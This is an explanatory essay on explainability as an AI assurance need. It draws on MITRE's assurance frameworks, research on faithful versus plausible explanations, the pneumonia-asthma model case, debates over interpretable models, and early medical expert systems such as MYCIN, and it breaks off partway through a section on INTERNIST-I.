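# Explainability as an AI assurance need: why users must be able to see the reasons for a recommendation

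## What is an AI assurance need, and what does explainability mean as one?

AI assurance is the process of discovering, assessing and managing the risks of an AI system throughout its life, and of justifying confidence in it. Explainability is one of the properties that people doing this work look for. An explainable system gives an accurate account of how or why it produced an output. This matters most when a person has to decide whether to follow a program's recommendation, such as a doctor considering a suggested treatment or a caseworker reviewing a flagged benefit claim. The case for explainability is that nobody can make that decision well without being able to find the reasons for the recommendation.

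The definition of assurance follows one from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a process for finding, assessing and managing risk over the life of a system "so that it operates effectively to the benefit of its stakeholders". The word "effectively" makes this definition much broader, and Robbins and colleagues include minor risks that only make a system less useful as well as risks to life and property. On this view a recommender has an assurance problem if everyone ignores its advice because they cannot see where it comes from, even if nobody comes to harm.

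Other definitions differ mainly in emphasis. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a set of ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is, and counts over 524 companies in the British market for it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on distinguishing assurance from auditing. In its terms, an audit mostly happens after deployment and checks whether the system's results break the rules. Assurance also examines how people built and run the system, and it starts early enough to change the design. The paper acknowledges that other writers use "audit" for both. The difference in timing matters for explainability because it is much easier to give users access to reasons while a system is being designed than to add that access afterwards.

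### From a need to evidence

An assurance need is a property that stakeholders need a system to have, and whose absence creates a risk. People usually state needs too loosely to test. For example, a bank might want its loan officers to understand the software's output. Someone must rewrite this need as a requirement, a statement that can be tested to show whether the system meets it. Testers then run the test and keep the result as evidence for an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

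Robbins and colleagues build most of this chain into an "assurance plan", a document that accompanies the system for its whole life. The plan records the needs, the requirements and the rationale for them, and every requirement must be testable. It also provides for verification, which checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks whether it satisfies the needs. A system can pass every test and still leave a need unmet if the requirement translated that need poorly. This is a real risk with explainability. "Every recommendation comes with its three most important inputs" looks like a good requirement, but if the tester checks only that three inputs appear on the screen, a system could pass with a list that is wrong or that no loan officer can use.

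One of MITRE's pilot projects shows how an assurance need can guide design and testing. The team developed a prototype hospital robot that finds a patient, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. One need was that patients and clinicians should accept the robot, which meant, among other things, that it should not waste their time. The team expected the robot to get lost often, which would waste time and could delay treatment. A requirement might therefore limit how often it gets lost. The team added an independent positioning system, similar to indoor GPS, to check the robot's location. They then tested the risks offline, in simulation, on the robot itself and with human participants. By then they were tracking 58 risks, and the tests indicated that the design controlled them adequately.

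### MITRE's map of needs

People have to agree on what to call a need before they can test for it, and in AI assurance they mostly do not. *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on the subject, with no common vocabulary. For example, a much-cited 2020 review by Fjeld and colleagues treats transparency and explainability as a single theme, while the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pairs transparency with accountability, and explainability with interpretability. Two people can therefore agree that a system must be "transparent" and want quite different things from it.

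To build MITRE's map of assurance needs, Ward and colleagues collected about 50 documents, picked the ten most comprehensive, and extracted every distinct concept from them. They separated ideas that the frameworks had lumped together and merged different names for the same idea. They then grouped the results, tried the draft on stakeholders, and sampled the remaining frameworks at random until nothing more needed changing. The final map has 11 categories: integrity-enabled, effective, secure, governable, safe, accountable, private, interpretable, equitable, human-empowered and civil. These contain 66 specific needs, including repeats, because some needs belong to several categories. "Transparent", for example, appears seven times, each with a slightly different explanation.

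A map made this way is a good record of what framework writers ask for. It is much weaker evidence of what makes systems succeed or fail, because any concept that appears in the documents goes on the map, whatever the writers' reasons for including it. Explainability's place there shows that people widely regard it as a need, but not whether they are right.

The category "interpretable" covers whatever makes a system's processes and outputs "apparent and meaningful" for its users' purposes. It contains six specific needs: clear, comprehensible, explainable, justifiable, transparent, and support for collaboration and communication. "Traceable" is listed under "accountable", though many people would expect to find it here.

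### Explainable, and four words close to it

Suppose a bank's model assesses a loan application and recommends refusal. The only reason shown to the loan officer is that the applicant's debts are high relative to income. This is true, and the bank's policy accepts it as a ground for refusal. But it had almost no effect on the model's score, which was low because of the applicant's postcode.

The bank does document the model and its data for staff, give officers a guide to the model's purpose and the sort of borrower it was trained on, and log the inputs and model version for every recommendation. The table compares this system with shortened versions of MITRE's definitions.

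| Need | What the system must make possible | The loan recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent | Stakeholders can see what the system does and with which data, algorithms and models | Met. Staff can look up the model and the data behind the scores. |
| Comprehensible | Users can get enough context on request (goals, inputs, assumptions, operating conditions) to form a working picture of the system, and so to judge or anticipate its outputs | Partly met. The guide helps the officer to spot an applicant unlike the borrowers in the data. It would not lead her to expect that a postcode can sink an application. |
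| Justifiable | There is an adequate reason for the outcome, one that survives scrutiny, whether or not it was the cause | Met. High debt relative to income is a sound ground for refusal. |
| Traceable | People can follow an outcome back to its cause or causes | Met. An engineer with the log can rerun the case and find the postcode. |
| Explainable | The system can describe how or why it produced the output, capturing what actually led to it, with supporting evidence | Not met. The reason on the screen is not the reason for the score. |

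Most of the difficulty lies in telling a "justifiable" recommendation from an "explainable" one. The officer has been given a good reason to refuse this applicant, and refusing may even be the right decision. But the model will also mark down the next applicant from the same postcode, who has hardly any debt, and the screen will show some other respectable reason. An officer who sees only justifications cannot notice the pattern. If the screen had shown the postcode instead, the recommendation would have been explainable but not justifiable, because the bank could hardly defend refusing people for where they live. That failure is more useful, because the officer can see that something is wrong and overrule the recommendation.

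Traceability does not help the officer either. She has to decide this afternoon, while the log lets an engineer discover the postcode after a complaint, perhaps months later. The map presumably lists "traceable" under accountability because traceability serves the people who investigate an outcome more than the people who act on it.

MITRE's definition of "explainable" draws on NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under those principles, a system should give evidence or reasons for its outcomes ("explanation"). Its explanations should be understandable to the individual user ("meaningful") and correctly reflect the process that generated the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output ("knowledge limits"). MITRE's definition covers evidence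 and accuracy but doesn't require that the user understand the explanation. A complete printout of the arithmetic inside a large neural network, with evidence that the printout was correct, would satisfy its literal wording. MITRE addresses understanding elsewhere, partly under "comprehensible" and partly in the definition of the whole category. A user who wants reasons needs an explanation that is both accurate and easy enough for her to follow.

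### The sample entry

MITRE uses the map in interviews with organisations that are building or buying AI systems. Ward, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance (v1.0)*, give interviewers a form for writing down each need and the reason for it. The first row already has something in it:

| Category | Specific need | Assurance need ("What") | Rationale ("Why") |
|---|---|---|---|
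| Interpretable | Explainable | "User needs to understand the reasoning behind recommendations." | "Previous systems failed because users could not determine reasons for recommendations" |

This entry is an example of how to fill in the form. Each of its cells begins with "e.g.", and the rows below are blank. It gives no system, date, industry or source, so it can't be cited as evidence that any system has failed in this way.

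It may still reflect something MITRE's staff had come across. Under the protocol, interviewers classify the reason for each need, and one class, "lesson learned", covers needs that came out of a review of an incident. The model wording is "Previous implementation failed to be adopted, in part, due to this". This is more careful than the sentence on the form, which says "because" without "in part". It also makes clear that people did not adopt the system, whereas "failed" on its own could equally mean that users followed bad advice and somebody got hurt. These are nearly opposite problems, and missing reasons might contribute to either.

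The need in this entry is also slightly stricter than its label, "explainability", suggests. The user should *understand* the reasoning, but as the neural-network printout shows, a system could be explainable in MITRE's sense without the user understanding any of it.

### Users, explanations and reliance

The user is the person who receives a recommendation and decides whether to act on it, such as a doctor, an operator or a caseworker. The affected person is the person the decision is about, such as a patient, a benefit claimant or a loan applicant. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction between "end-users" and "impacted communities", though they include advocates and representatives in the latter. The two groups want reasons for different purposes. A loan officer wants to know whether to trust the recommendation, while a refused applicant wants to know whether to contest the decision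 or what to change before applying again. Affected people are also easy to leave out. Kim and colleagues designed their assurance process to cover them, but in its two trials, on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, they interviewed only staff and end-users.

Explanations differ in scope as well. Some account for a single output, such as why an applicant was refused. Others describe the whole model, such as how much weight it gives to income, debt and postcode across all applications. Neither kind can replace the other, because postcode might matter very little on average and still decide a particular case.

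An inherently interpretable model hardly needs a separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Examples include a short list of rules and a scorecard whose points the officer can add up herself. For models too large to follow, developers often use feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. An attribution is a second calculation about the model, so unlike the scorecard's own arithmetic, it can misrepresent how the model produced its output.

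Researchers therefore ask whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what actually drove the output, as well as *plausible*, meaning that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about software that processes language, gives an example of an explanation that can be plausible without being faithful. Developers can attach a text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations that people have written. The generator will become good at producing the kind of thing people say when they explain a decision, but nothing guarantees that its text has any connection with how the model reached its decision. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where legal consequences depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility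 as the power to convince people of the model's prediction, whether or not the model was correct.

The explanation on the loan officer's screen was plausible but unfaithful. In MITRE's vocabulary, "explainable" requires faithfulness, but "justifiable" does not. A plausible explanation isn't necessarily justifiable, since people are sometimes convinced by bad reasons.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of work on large general-purpose models, still gives plausibility and faithfulness as the two usual criteria for evaluating explanations. One method it describes for scoring plausibility compares the words an explanation picks out with the words human annotators highlighted to justify their own decisions. An explanation can score very well on this measure even if the model relied on something else entirely.

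Explainability matters because it affects what users do with a recommendation. Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is correct. An explanation that only makes users more inclined to agree will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Whether that is an improvement overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. To reduce both, an explanation has to help users tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

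*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), a study of language models that explain their answers in words, argues for insisting on faithfulness partly because people can over-rely on explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. It also found that explanations that scored higher for plausibility tended to score higher for faithfulness. This is mildly reassuring, but the sample was small and another language model scored plausibility.

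### Three questions for an alleged failure

Evidence for the rationale on MITRE's form would have to show that a system's opacity caused its failure. An example of a system that was opaque and failed is not enough, because failure and opacity are both common in AI systems and some will have both. Three questions help determine whether the opacity was the cause.

MITRE's sample entry is about users, so a case is an example of it only if the system failed because its users could not determine the reasons. If the loan officer could see that the postcode was a reason and the applicant could not, the case may be a strong argument for telling applicants more, but it doesn't fit the entry, because the officer was the user. It also matters whether anyone could have shown the reasons, or whether even the developers did not know them.

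**Would seeing the reasons have exposed the error?** Sometimes it clearly would, as with the postcode. But if a clerk had left a digit out of the applicant's income, a faithful explanation would be that the income was too low. The officer, looking at the same wrong figure, would see nothing odd, while the applicant would spot the mistake at once. If the model were inaccurate but its inputs and weights looked sensible, a faithful explanation might reassure everybody. Where the failure was that people would not use the system, the question becomes whether they would have used it if they had seen the reasons, and whether they would have been right to.

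Robbins and colleagues concluded from their pilots that one harmful impact can involve several assurance problems, and that one problem can lead to several impacts. An organisation that leaves its users without reasons may well also have done too little to test the model, check the data, or give staff the time and authority to disagree. If the loan officer has ninety seconds for each file and a manager who queries every override, even an excellent explanation may not change what she does.

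## Why would a user need the reasons if the system is usually right?

A loan officer whose software is right nine times out of ten can match that accuracy by always agreeing with it. If she would do worse on her own, always agreeing seems sensible, and reading the reasons seems a waste of time. There are several arguments that she needs the reasons anyway. It helps to separate them, because some are arguments for giving reasons to somebody else.

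Most obviously, seeing the reasons might help the user catch a mistake. The system is right nine times in ten on average, but she can't tell from that whether it is right about the application in front of her. If it recommends refusal because of "no regular income" and she has just read payslips that show one, she can overrule it without knowing anything else about the model.

Reasons also help her combine the recommendation with facts the system lacks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. The score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves. A judge who assumes the score already includes it will leave it out, and Rudin thinks many judges may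 not know that it's missing.

The officer may also have to justify her decision to her manager. "The software recommended it" is a real reason if the software has a good record, but it is the same reason for every applicant, so her manager learns nothing from it about this one.

The applicant also needs reasons if he wants to contest a refusal, and he would need them even if the officer did not. Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that he can correct a wrong figure once he knows which data the bank used, but he can't dispute the reasoning without knowing what it was. Some philosophers think he is owed the reasons even if they never change an outcome. Kate Vredenburgh, for example, bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy", which includes planning around the rules that affect you and holding people to account for mistakes.

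Developers can also use reasons to fix the system. The University of York's *Explainability*, a page of guidance on assurance, says explanations can be used to justify a decision, correct errors during training, improve performance, and discover which characteristics have a significant effect on what the system learns. The last three purposes are mostly developers' work, and the first is meant for an assurance or regulatory process. The list omits the purpose in MITRE's sample entry, which is to help a user decide about a recommendation. An organisation could therefore serve all four of York's purposes with explanations that only its developers, assessors and regulators see.

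### When overruling the system pays

Some simple arithmetic shows what reasons would have to do for the officer. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects, and *w* the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Assume that whenever she rejects a wrong recommendation she makes the right decision instead, and that whenever she rejects a right one she makes a wrong decision. This is always so when there are only two options, such as approving and refusing. Compared with accepting everything, the share of correct decisions then changes by

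gain = *c*(1 − *a*) − *wa*

The first term is the errors she catches, and the second is the good advice she rejects. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 applications.

| What the user does | System's accuracy | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |
| Rejects selectively | 90% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 920 |
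| Rejects 5% at random | 90% | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 860 |
| Rejects selectively, at the same rates | 99% | 4 of 10 | 22 of 990 | 972 |

The selective user gains because 40 of the 60 recommendations she rejects are wrong. The random user rejects a similar number, 50, but only 5 of them are wrong. In general, a user gains only if more than half of the recommendations she rejects are wrong. Reasons therefore have to help her tell good advice from bad, because reasons that only make her more sceptical will do harm.

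This gets harder as the system improves. She has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one if the system is 90% accurate, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 99% accurate. In the last row of the table, the officer is as good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones as before, but she now makes fewer correct decisions than the 990 she would have made by accepting everything.

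The formula assumes that a user who spots a wrong recommendation will then choose correctly, which may not happen when there are more than two options. If the selective user at 90% accuracy found the right answer for only half of the 40 errors she caught, her gain would disappear. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose that sending home a patient who needs hospital care is 20 times as bad as admitting one who doesn't. A doctor should then overrule advice to send a patient home whenever it has more than a one in 21 chance of being wrong, even though most of the advice she overrules will be right.

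All of this assumes that the system's accuracy is known. Developers usually measure accuracy on past cases, but a system can do very well on those and still give dangerous advice. The standard example involves pneumonia.

### Asthma and the pneumonia models

In the 1990s, American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. The researchers built the models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352, in which about 11% of the patients had died. They measured each model's error rate as the share of patients who had died among those it rated most likely to survive. When the models picked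 about 30% of the patients, the error rate was below 1.5%. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced if-then rules people could read. On one dataset, it produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But if a hospital used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would deprive asthma patients of the treatment that had kept them alive.

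The rule did not show this. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule at their next meeting, and the doctors worked out the reason for it. They added that people with asthma probably notice trouble breathing earlier and get care sooner. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see what it had learned and ask people who knew how hospitals worked to explain why.

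More testing on the same records would not have exposed the problem. The patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule was correct for them too, and using it would have improved a model's score.

The project had also trained neural networks, which were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They had not found the asthma pattern inside a network, but they reasoned that the networks must have learned it if the less accurate rule learner had. They knew of ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that there might be other patterns like it that they didn't know to look for. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also get unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might then recommend sending them home.

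They used logistic regression instead, which gives each input a weight and adds up the results. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight and change it. How much accuracy they lost depended on the data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one dataset, but the difference was only about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients.

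Caruana and colleagues returned to those patients in 2015 with a newer kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It calculates a risk score as

score = baseline + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, that a doctor can see on a chart. Each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, and appears as a heat map. The model had 56 of these terms and scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, a much less readable method that combines many decision trees.

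The asthma pattern was there again, and so were two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. If further investigation confirmed this, an expert could delete those terms or redraw the curves. The chart for heart rate showed no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the database recorded normal readings as zero.

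This is strong evidence that developers should be able to read a model before anyone relies on it, but weaker evidence about users, because the researchers caught the problem before the networks reached any doctor. A doctor who saw "low risk, partly because of asthma" might well have objected, as the project's doctors did, but nobody tested whether one would.

Researchers can also spot the danger by checking whether the data can answer their question, but a readable model helps them find which patients it affects. Cooper and colleagues said openly that their approach assumed that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma patients are an obvious exception once somebody thinks of them. Caruana says that the asthma pattern isn't right or wrong in itself. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should use it, but a hospital deciding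 whom to admit should not. Knowing that the assumption was shaky didn't tell the researchers which patients it failed for. The readable model gave them a list of possible exceptions, including two that they hadn't thought of.

### The case for relying on accuracy

The philosopher Alex London thinks demanding reasons can harm patients. In Buijsman's summary, London argues that people are not very good at explaining their own decisions, and that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. Doctors have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades without being sure how it works. London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. If hospitals choose an explainable system over a more accurate opaque one, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have tests they don't need.

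The comparison with lithium is a good one, but it sets a high standard for the AI system. Doctors can trust a drug they don't understand because trials have compared patients who took it with patients who didn't. The pneumonia models had only been shown to predict deaths under existing care. Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial much closer to a drug trial, in which researchers would compare outcomes for patients whose doctors had the model's advice with outcomes for patients whose doctors did not. An opaque system would have a strong claim to use if it had passed such a trial, but not if it had only scored well on old records.

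Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who also defend opaque systems, hold that doctors are justified in trusting a system if it comes from a reliable process, and they count expert knowledge as part of what makes a process reliable. Buijsman gives the example of software that scores criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a test, but it would still fail their standard, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality. Their standard is sensible, but it still requires some explanation, since somebody has to know what the software bases its scores on before an expert can object.

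Maya Krishnan's objection is more detailed. She considers three problems that explanations are supposed to solve and argues that each has another solution:

- **Justification.** A user seems to need reasons before she is justified in accepting a recommendation. Krishnan replies that a good enough record of reliability can justify her.
- **Discrimination.** Explanations might reveal that a system treats some groups unfairly. Krishnan replies that people can detect this by comparing its outputs across groups, without looking inside.
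- **Reconciliation.** A user who disagrees with the system needs some way to settle the disagreement. Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system considered.

Her second reply works well for the loan officer's bank, which could find the postcode problem by comparing refusals across postcodes, if somebody thought to check. The pneumonia case is harder for her because the records of who died were misleading, so comparing death rates across groups would have confirmed that asthma patients died less often. A list of features would not have been enough either. Everyone on the project knew that asthma was one of the inputs, but they needed to know that it lowered the risk score.

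The philosopher Scott Robbins (not the Robbins of the MITRE paper) called explicability for AI "a misdirected principle with a catch" in the title of a 2019 paper. Buijsman groups him with writers who think that decisions need explanations. If that is right, Robbins is objecting to the demand that the AI itself be explained. A bank might owe an applicant a reason for refusing him without owing anyone an account of its software, as long as the officer who refused him had an adequate reason of her own.

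Buijsman replies that the critics, who care about outcomes, have been measuring the wrong thing. In high-stakes settings, the outcome usually also depends on a person using the system, and that person needs reasons too. In the arithmetic above, an accurate system has a high *a*, but the result also depends on *c* and *w*, and a user who sees only a recommendation and an accuracy figure has little basis for deciding what to reject. People often reject correct recommendations as well as accept wrong ones. In one experiment, participants with an 86% accurate adviser did no better than those without one, mostly because they stuck to their own first answers.

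This is a good argument that accuracy isn't enough, but it is less clear that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual kinds of explanation have made little or no difference to users in most experiments. He suggests that this is because they failed to give users real understanding, and he notes that users in these studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do. He may be right, but the claim becomes hard to test if every explanation that doesn't help can be dismissed as not really explaining. He also concedes that if an opaque system still led to better results despite these difficulties, someone who cared only about outcomes would have no objection to it.

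He himself proposes changing what the system does. One sepsis system, for example, suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best narrow them down. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results she understands, and she can explain it without mentioning the AI. Similarly, one health insurer uses software to approve some claims automatically and sends the rest to an employee, who assesses them without the system's help. Every customer whose claim fails can then get reasons from a person. The employee knows the software didn't approve the claim, which might influence her a little, but she has no recommendation to defer to. Arrangements like these allow reasoned decisions without making the model explainable, but they don't help a user whose job is to accept or reject the system's answer.

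### Explain the black box or replace it?

For that user, developers can either add explanations to a black box (a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret) or build a model that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that they should build the readable model for high-stakes decisions.

She mainly objects to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an existing model. She says that these "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the black box any more. If a simple stand-in agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, users can't tell which 10% it gets wrong. Even a stand-in that always agreed with the black box could give the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data she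 uses, so a stand-in that used race could predict COMPAS scores quite well even if COMPAS itself never used race.

An explanation can leave out most of a model and still be true, so Rudin's "must be wrong" goes too far. For example, "the refusal depended on the postcode" is correct if changing the postcode would have changed the result. But Rudin is right that users can't tell a true explanation from a false one by reading it. Hatherley et al. (2025) similarly argue in *Data over dialogue* that an added explainer is another source of uncertainty, because it may be unclear how it works and how faithful it is to the model. Some methods calculate directly from the model how much its output would change with each input, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is too sweeping when it says that the explaining mechanism has "no formal connection to the original model".

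Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate, at least for data that comes in tables with meaningful columns. Her best-known example is a short list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. On data from Broward County in Florida it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. An algorithm found the rules by minimising

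share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Short models also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

The pneumonia results support Rudin on accuracy, since the readable model did slightly better than its less readable rivals. But "readable" can be a generous description. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), which works on a model of the same family, calls the explanations from such models "lossless", which is true in the sense that the charts are the model. But a doctor in a hurry won't study 56 charts, and the model that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmissions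 had more than 4,000 terms. To explain its predictions for individual patients, they showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk and admitted that six couldn't tell the full story. So users of a large readable model may also see only a selection of reasons, with the difference that each reason shown is a real part of the calculation.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) give the fullest recent defence of post hoc explanations in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that these explanations only approximate the model, but argue that an approximation can still be useful. Scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are literally false, and a rough explanation might similarly help a doctor predict how a recommendation would change if the patient's results were different. It can also help her make better decisions. In one study, radiologists who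 saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than with the system's output alone. Hatherley and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations made no difference or made things worse, so they claim only that explanations help under some conditions.

They also argue that critics apply a double standard, because people rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they really reached their judgments. An example in their own footnote shows the problem with this argument. A manager turns down a proposal and blames the budget, when he is really worried about his own job. The budget may be a good justification, but anyone who finds the money will still be turned down. The same will happen to the refused loan applicant if he pays off his debts when the model really rejected him because of his postcode.

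Grote's more practical test, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is how much harder opacity makes it to ensure that a medical model works for new patients or that doctors and the system make good decisions together. By that test, neither interpretable models nor black boxes with post hoc explanations are always better. Rudin's proposals for regulation leave room for both. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If an interpretable model did just as well, as in the pneumonia data, a hospital would have little justification for choosing a black box. If none did, the hospital could still use the black box, but its doctors would have only post hoc explanations or none at all.

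## Did medical advice systems fail because doctors could not see their reasons?

In the 1960s, researchers began writing programs to help doctors with diagnosis. Within about twenty years, some of them held a view very close to the rationale on MITRE's form. The best-known group, at Stanford University, built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. They believed that doctors had rejected earlier, purely statistical programs largely because those programs could not explain their advice. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of a 1984 book about the project, they admitted that this was an intuition. They could have proved it only with a controlled study in a working clinic, and they never put MYCIN into a clinic.

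MYCIN is still a useful case, because it could explain its advice in detail and doctors never used it routinely to treat patients.

### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN advised on meningitis and infections of the blood. Experts had supplied its medical knowledge as if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is round and Gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), it is probably *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8 on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). To identify an organism, MYCIN looked for rules that could do so, then derived each fact they needed from further rules or asked the doctor for it.

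The explanations began as a tool for finding bugs. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the 1984 book, reports that Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the current rule in LISP, the programming language MYCIN was written in. At a weekly meeting, the team realised that an English version would show doctors why the program was asking a particular question.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the finished version worked. The team built every rule from 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate a rule into English by filling in the blanks. During a consultation, it kept a "history tree" of each goal, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded. When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN moved up the tree from its question to the goal behind it. When the doctor typed HOW, it moved down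 from a conclusion to the rules and facts that supported it.

In one consultation, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays a message that this will help to determine the organism's category, along with rule 37. The program has already established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative", meaning that it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, MYCIN uses the rule to conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN shows that rule 3 uses the category to identify the organism.

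She then asks HOW it established that the organism was facultative. MYCIN cites rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). Finally, she asks how it established the Gram stain result. The answer is "You said so", with the number of the question she had answered.

These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules that had produced the advice. They could also expose a data-entry error, since a doctor who had typed the wrong stain result would see that the conclusion depended on it.

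Medical advice systems were better at showing which rule they had followed than whether the rule was sound. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, point out that the rules often left out the underlying medical causes. For example, MYCIN's rule for combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside did not mention that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. An expert would already know this, but a less experienced doctor would see the rule without learning the reason for it.

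### What doctors said they wanted

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, by Teach and Shortliffe, reports the Stanford group's 1980 survey of 146 doctors. Of these, 85 had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. The other 61 came from a second sample of 149 doctors who taught at Stanford's medical school or had links with it.

The doctors rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for nine of them.

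| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
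| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came first out of all 15, while on average the doctors did not insist that the system always be right. This makes sense if they expected to check its advice, since a doctor who can follow the reasoning might catch a mistake. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if it was very accurate.

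The survey can't really support that conclusion, because it measured what doctors said they wanted, not what they used. No doctor had to choose between an accurate program and one that explained itself, or wait half an hour for an explanation. The low rating for "little effort" is a reason to be cautious about the answers, since MYCIN's builders thought the effort of using it would be enough to make doctors reject it.

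The sample is also a problem because nearly all the doctors were academics or had academic links. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they can't generalise from this group with certainty, but on the next page they see "no reason to assume" that a national survey would give markedly different results.

They also recommended that explanations be "understandable and persuasive". An explanation can be both without being faithful, so a designer who followed this recommendation with another kind of program could easily end up with explanations that were only plausible.

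### INTERNIST-I and the "Greek Oracle"

At the University of Pittsburgh, another group built INTERNIST-I, which tried to diagnose diseases across the whole of internal medicine. It covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, describe how it scored each possible disease:

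score = findings explained + links to diseases already diagnosed − expected findings that are absent − findings left unexplained

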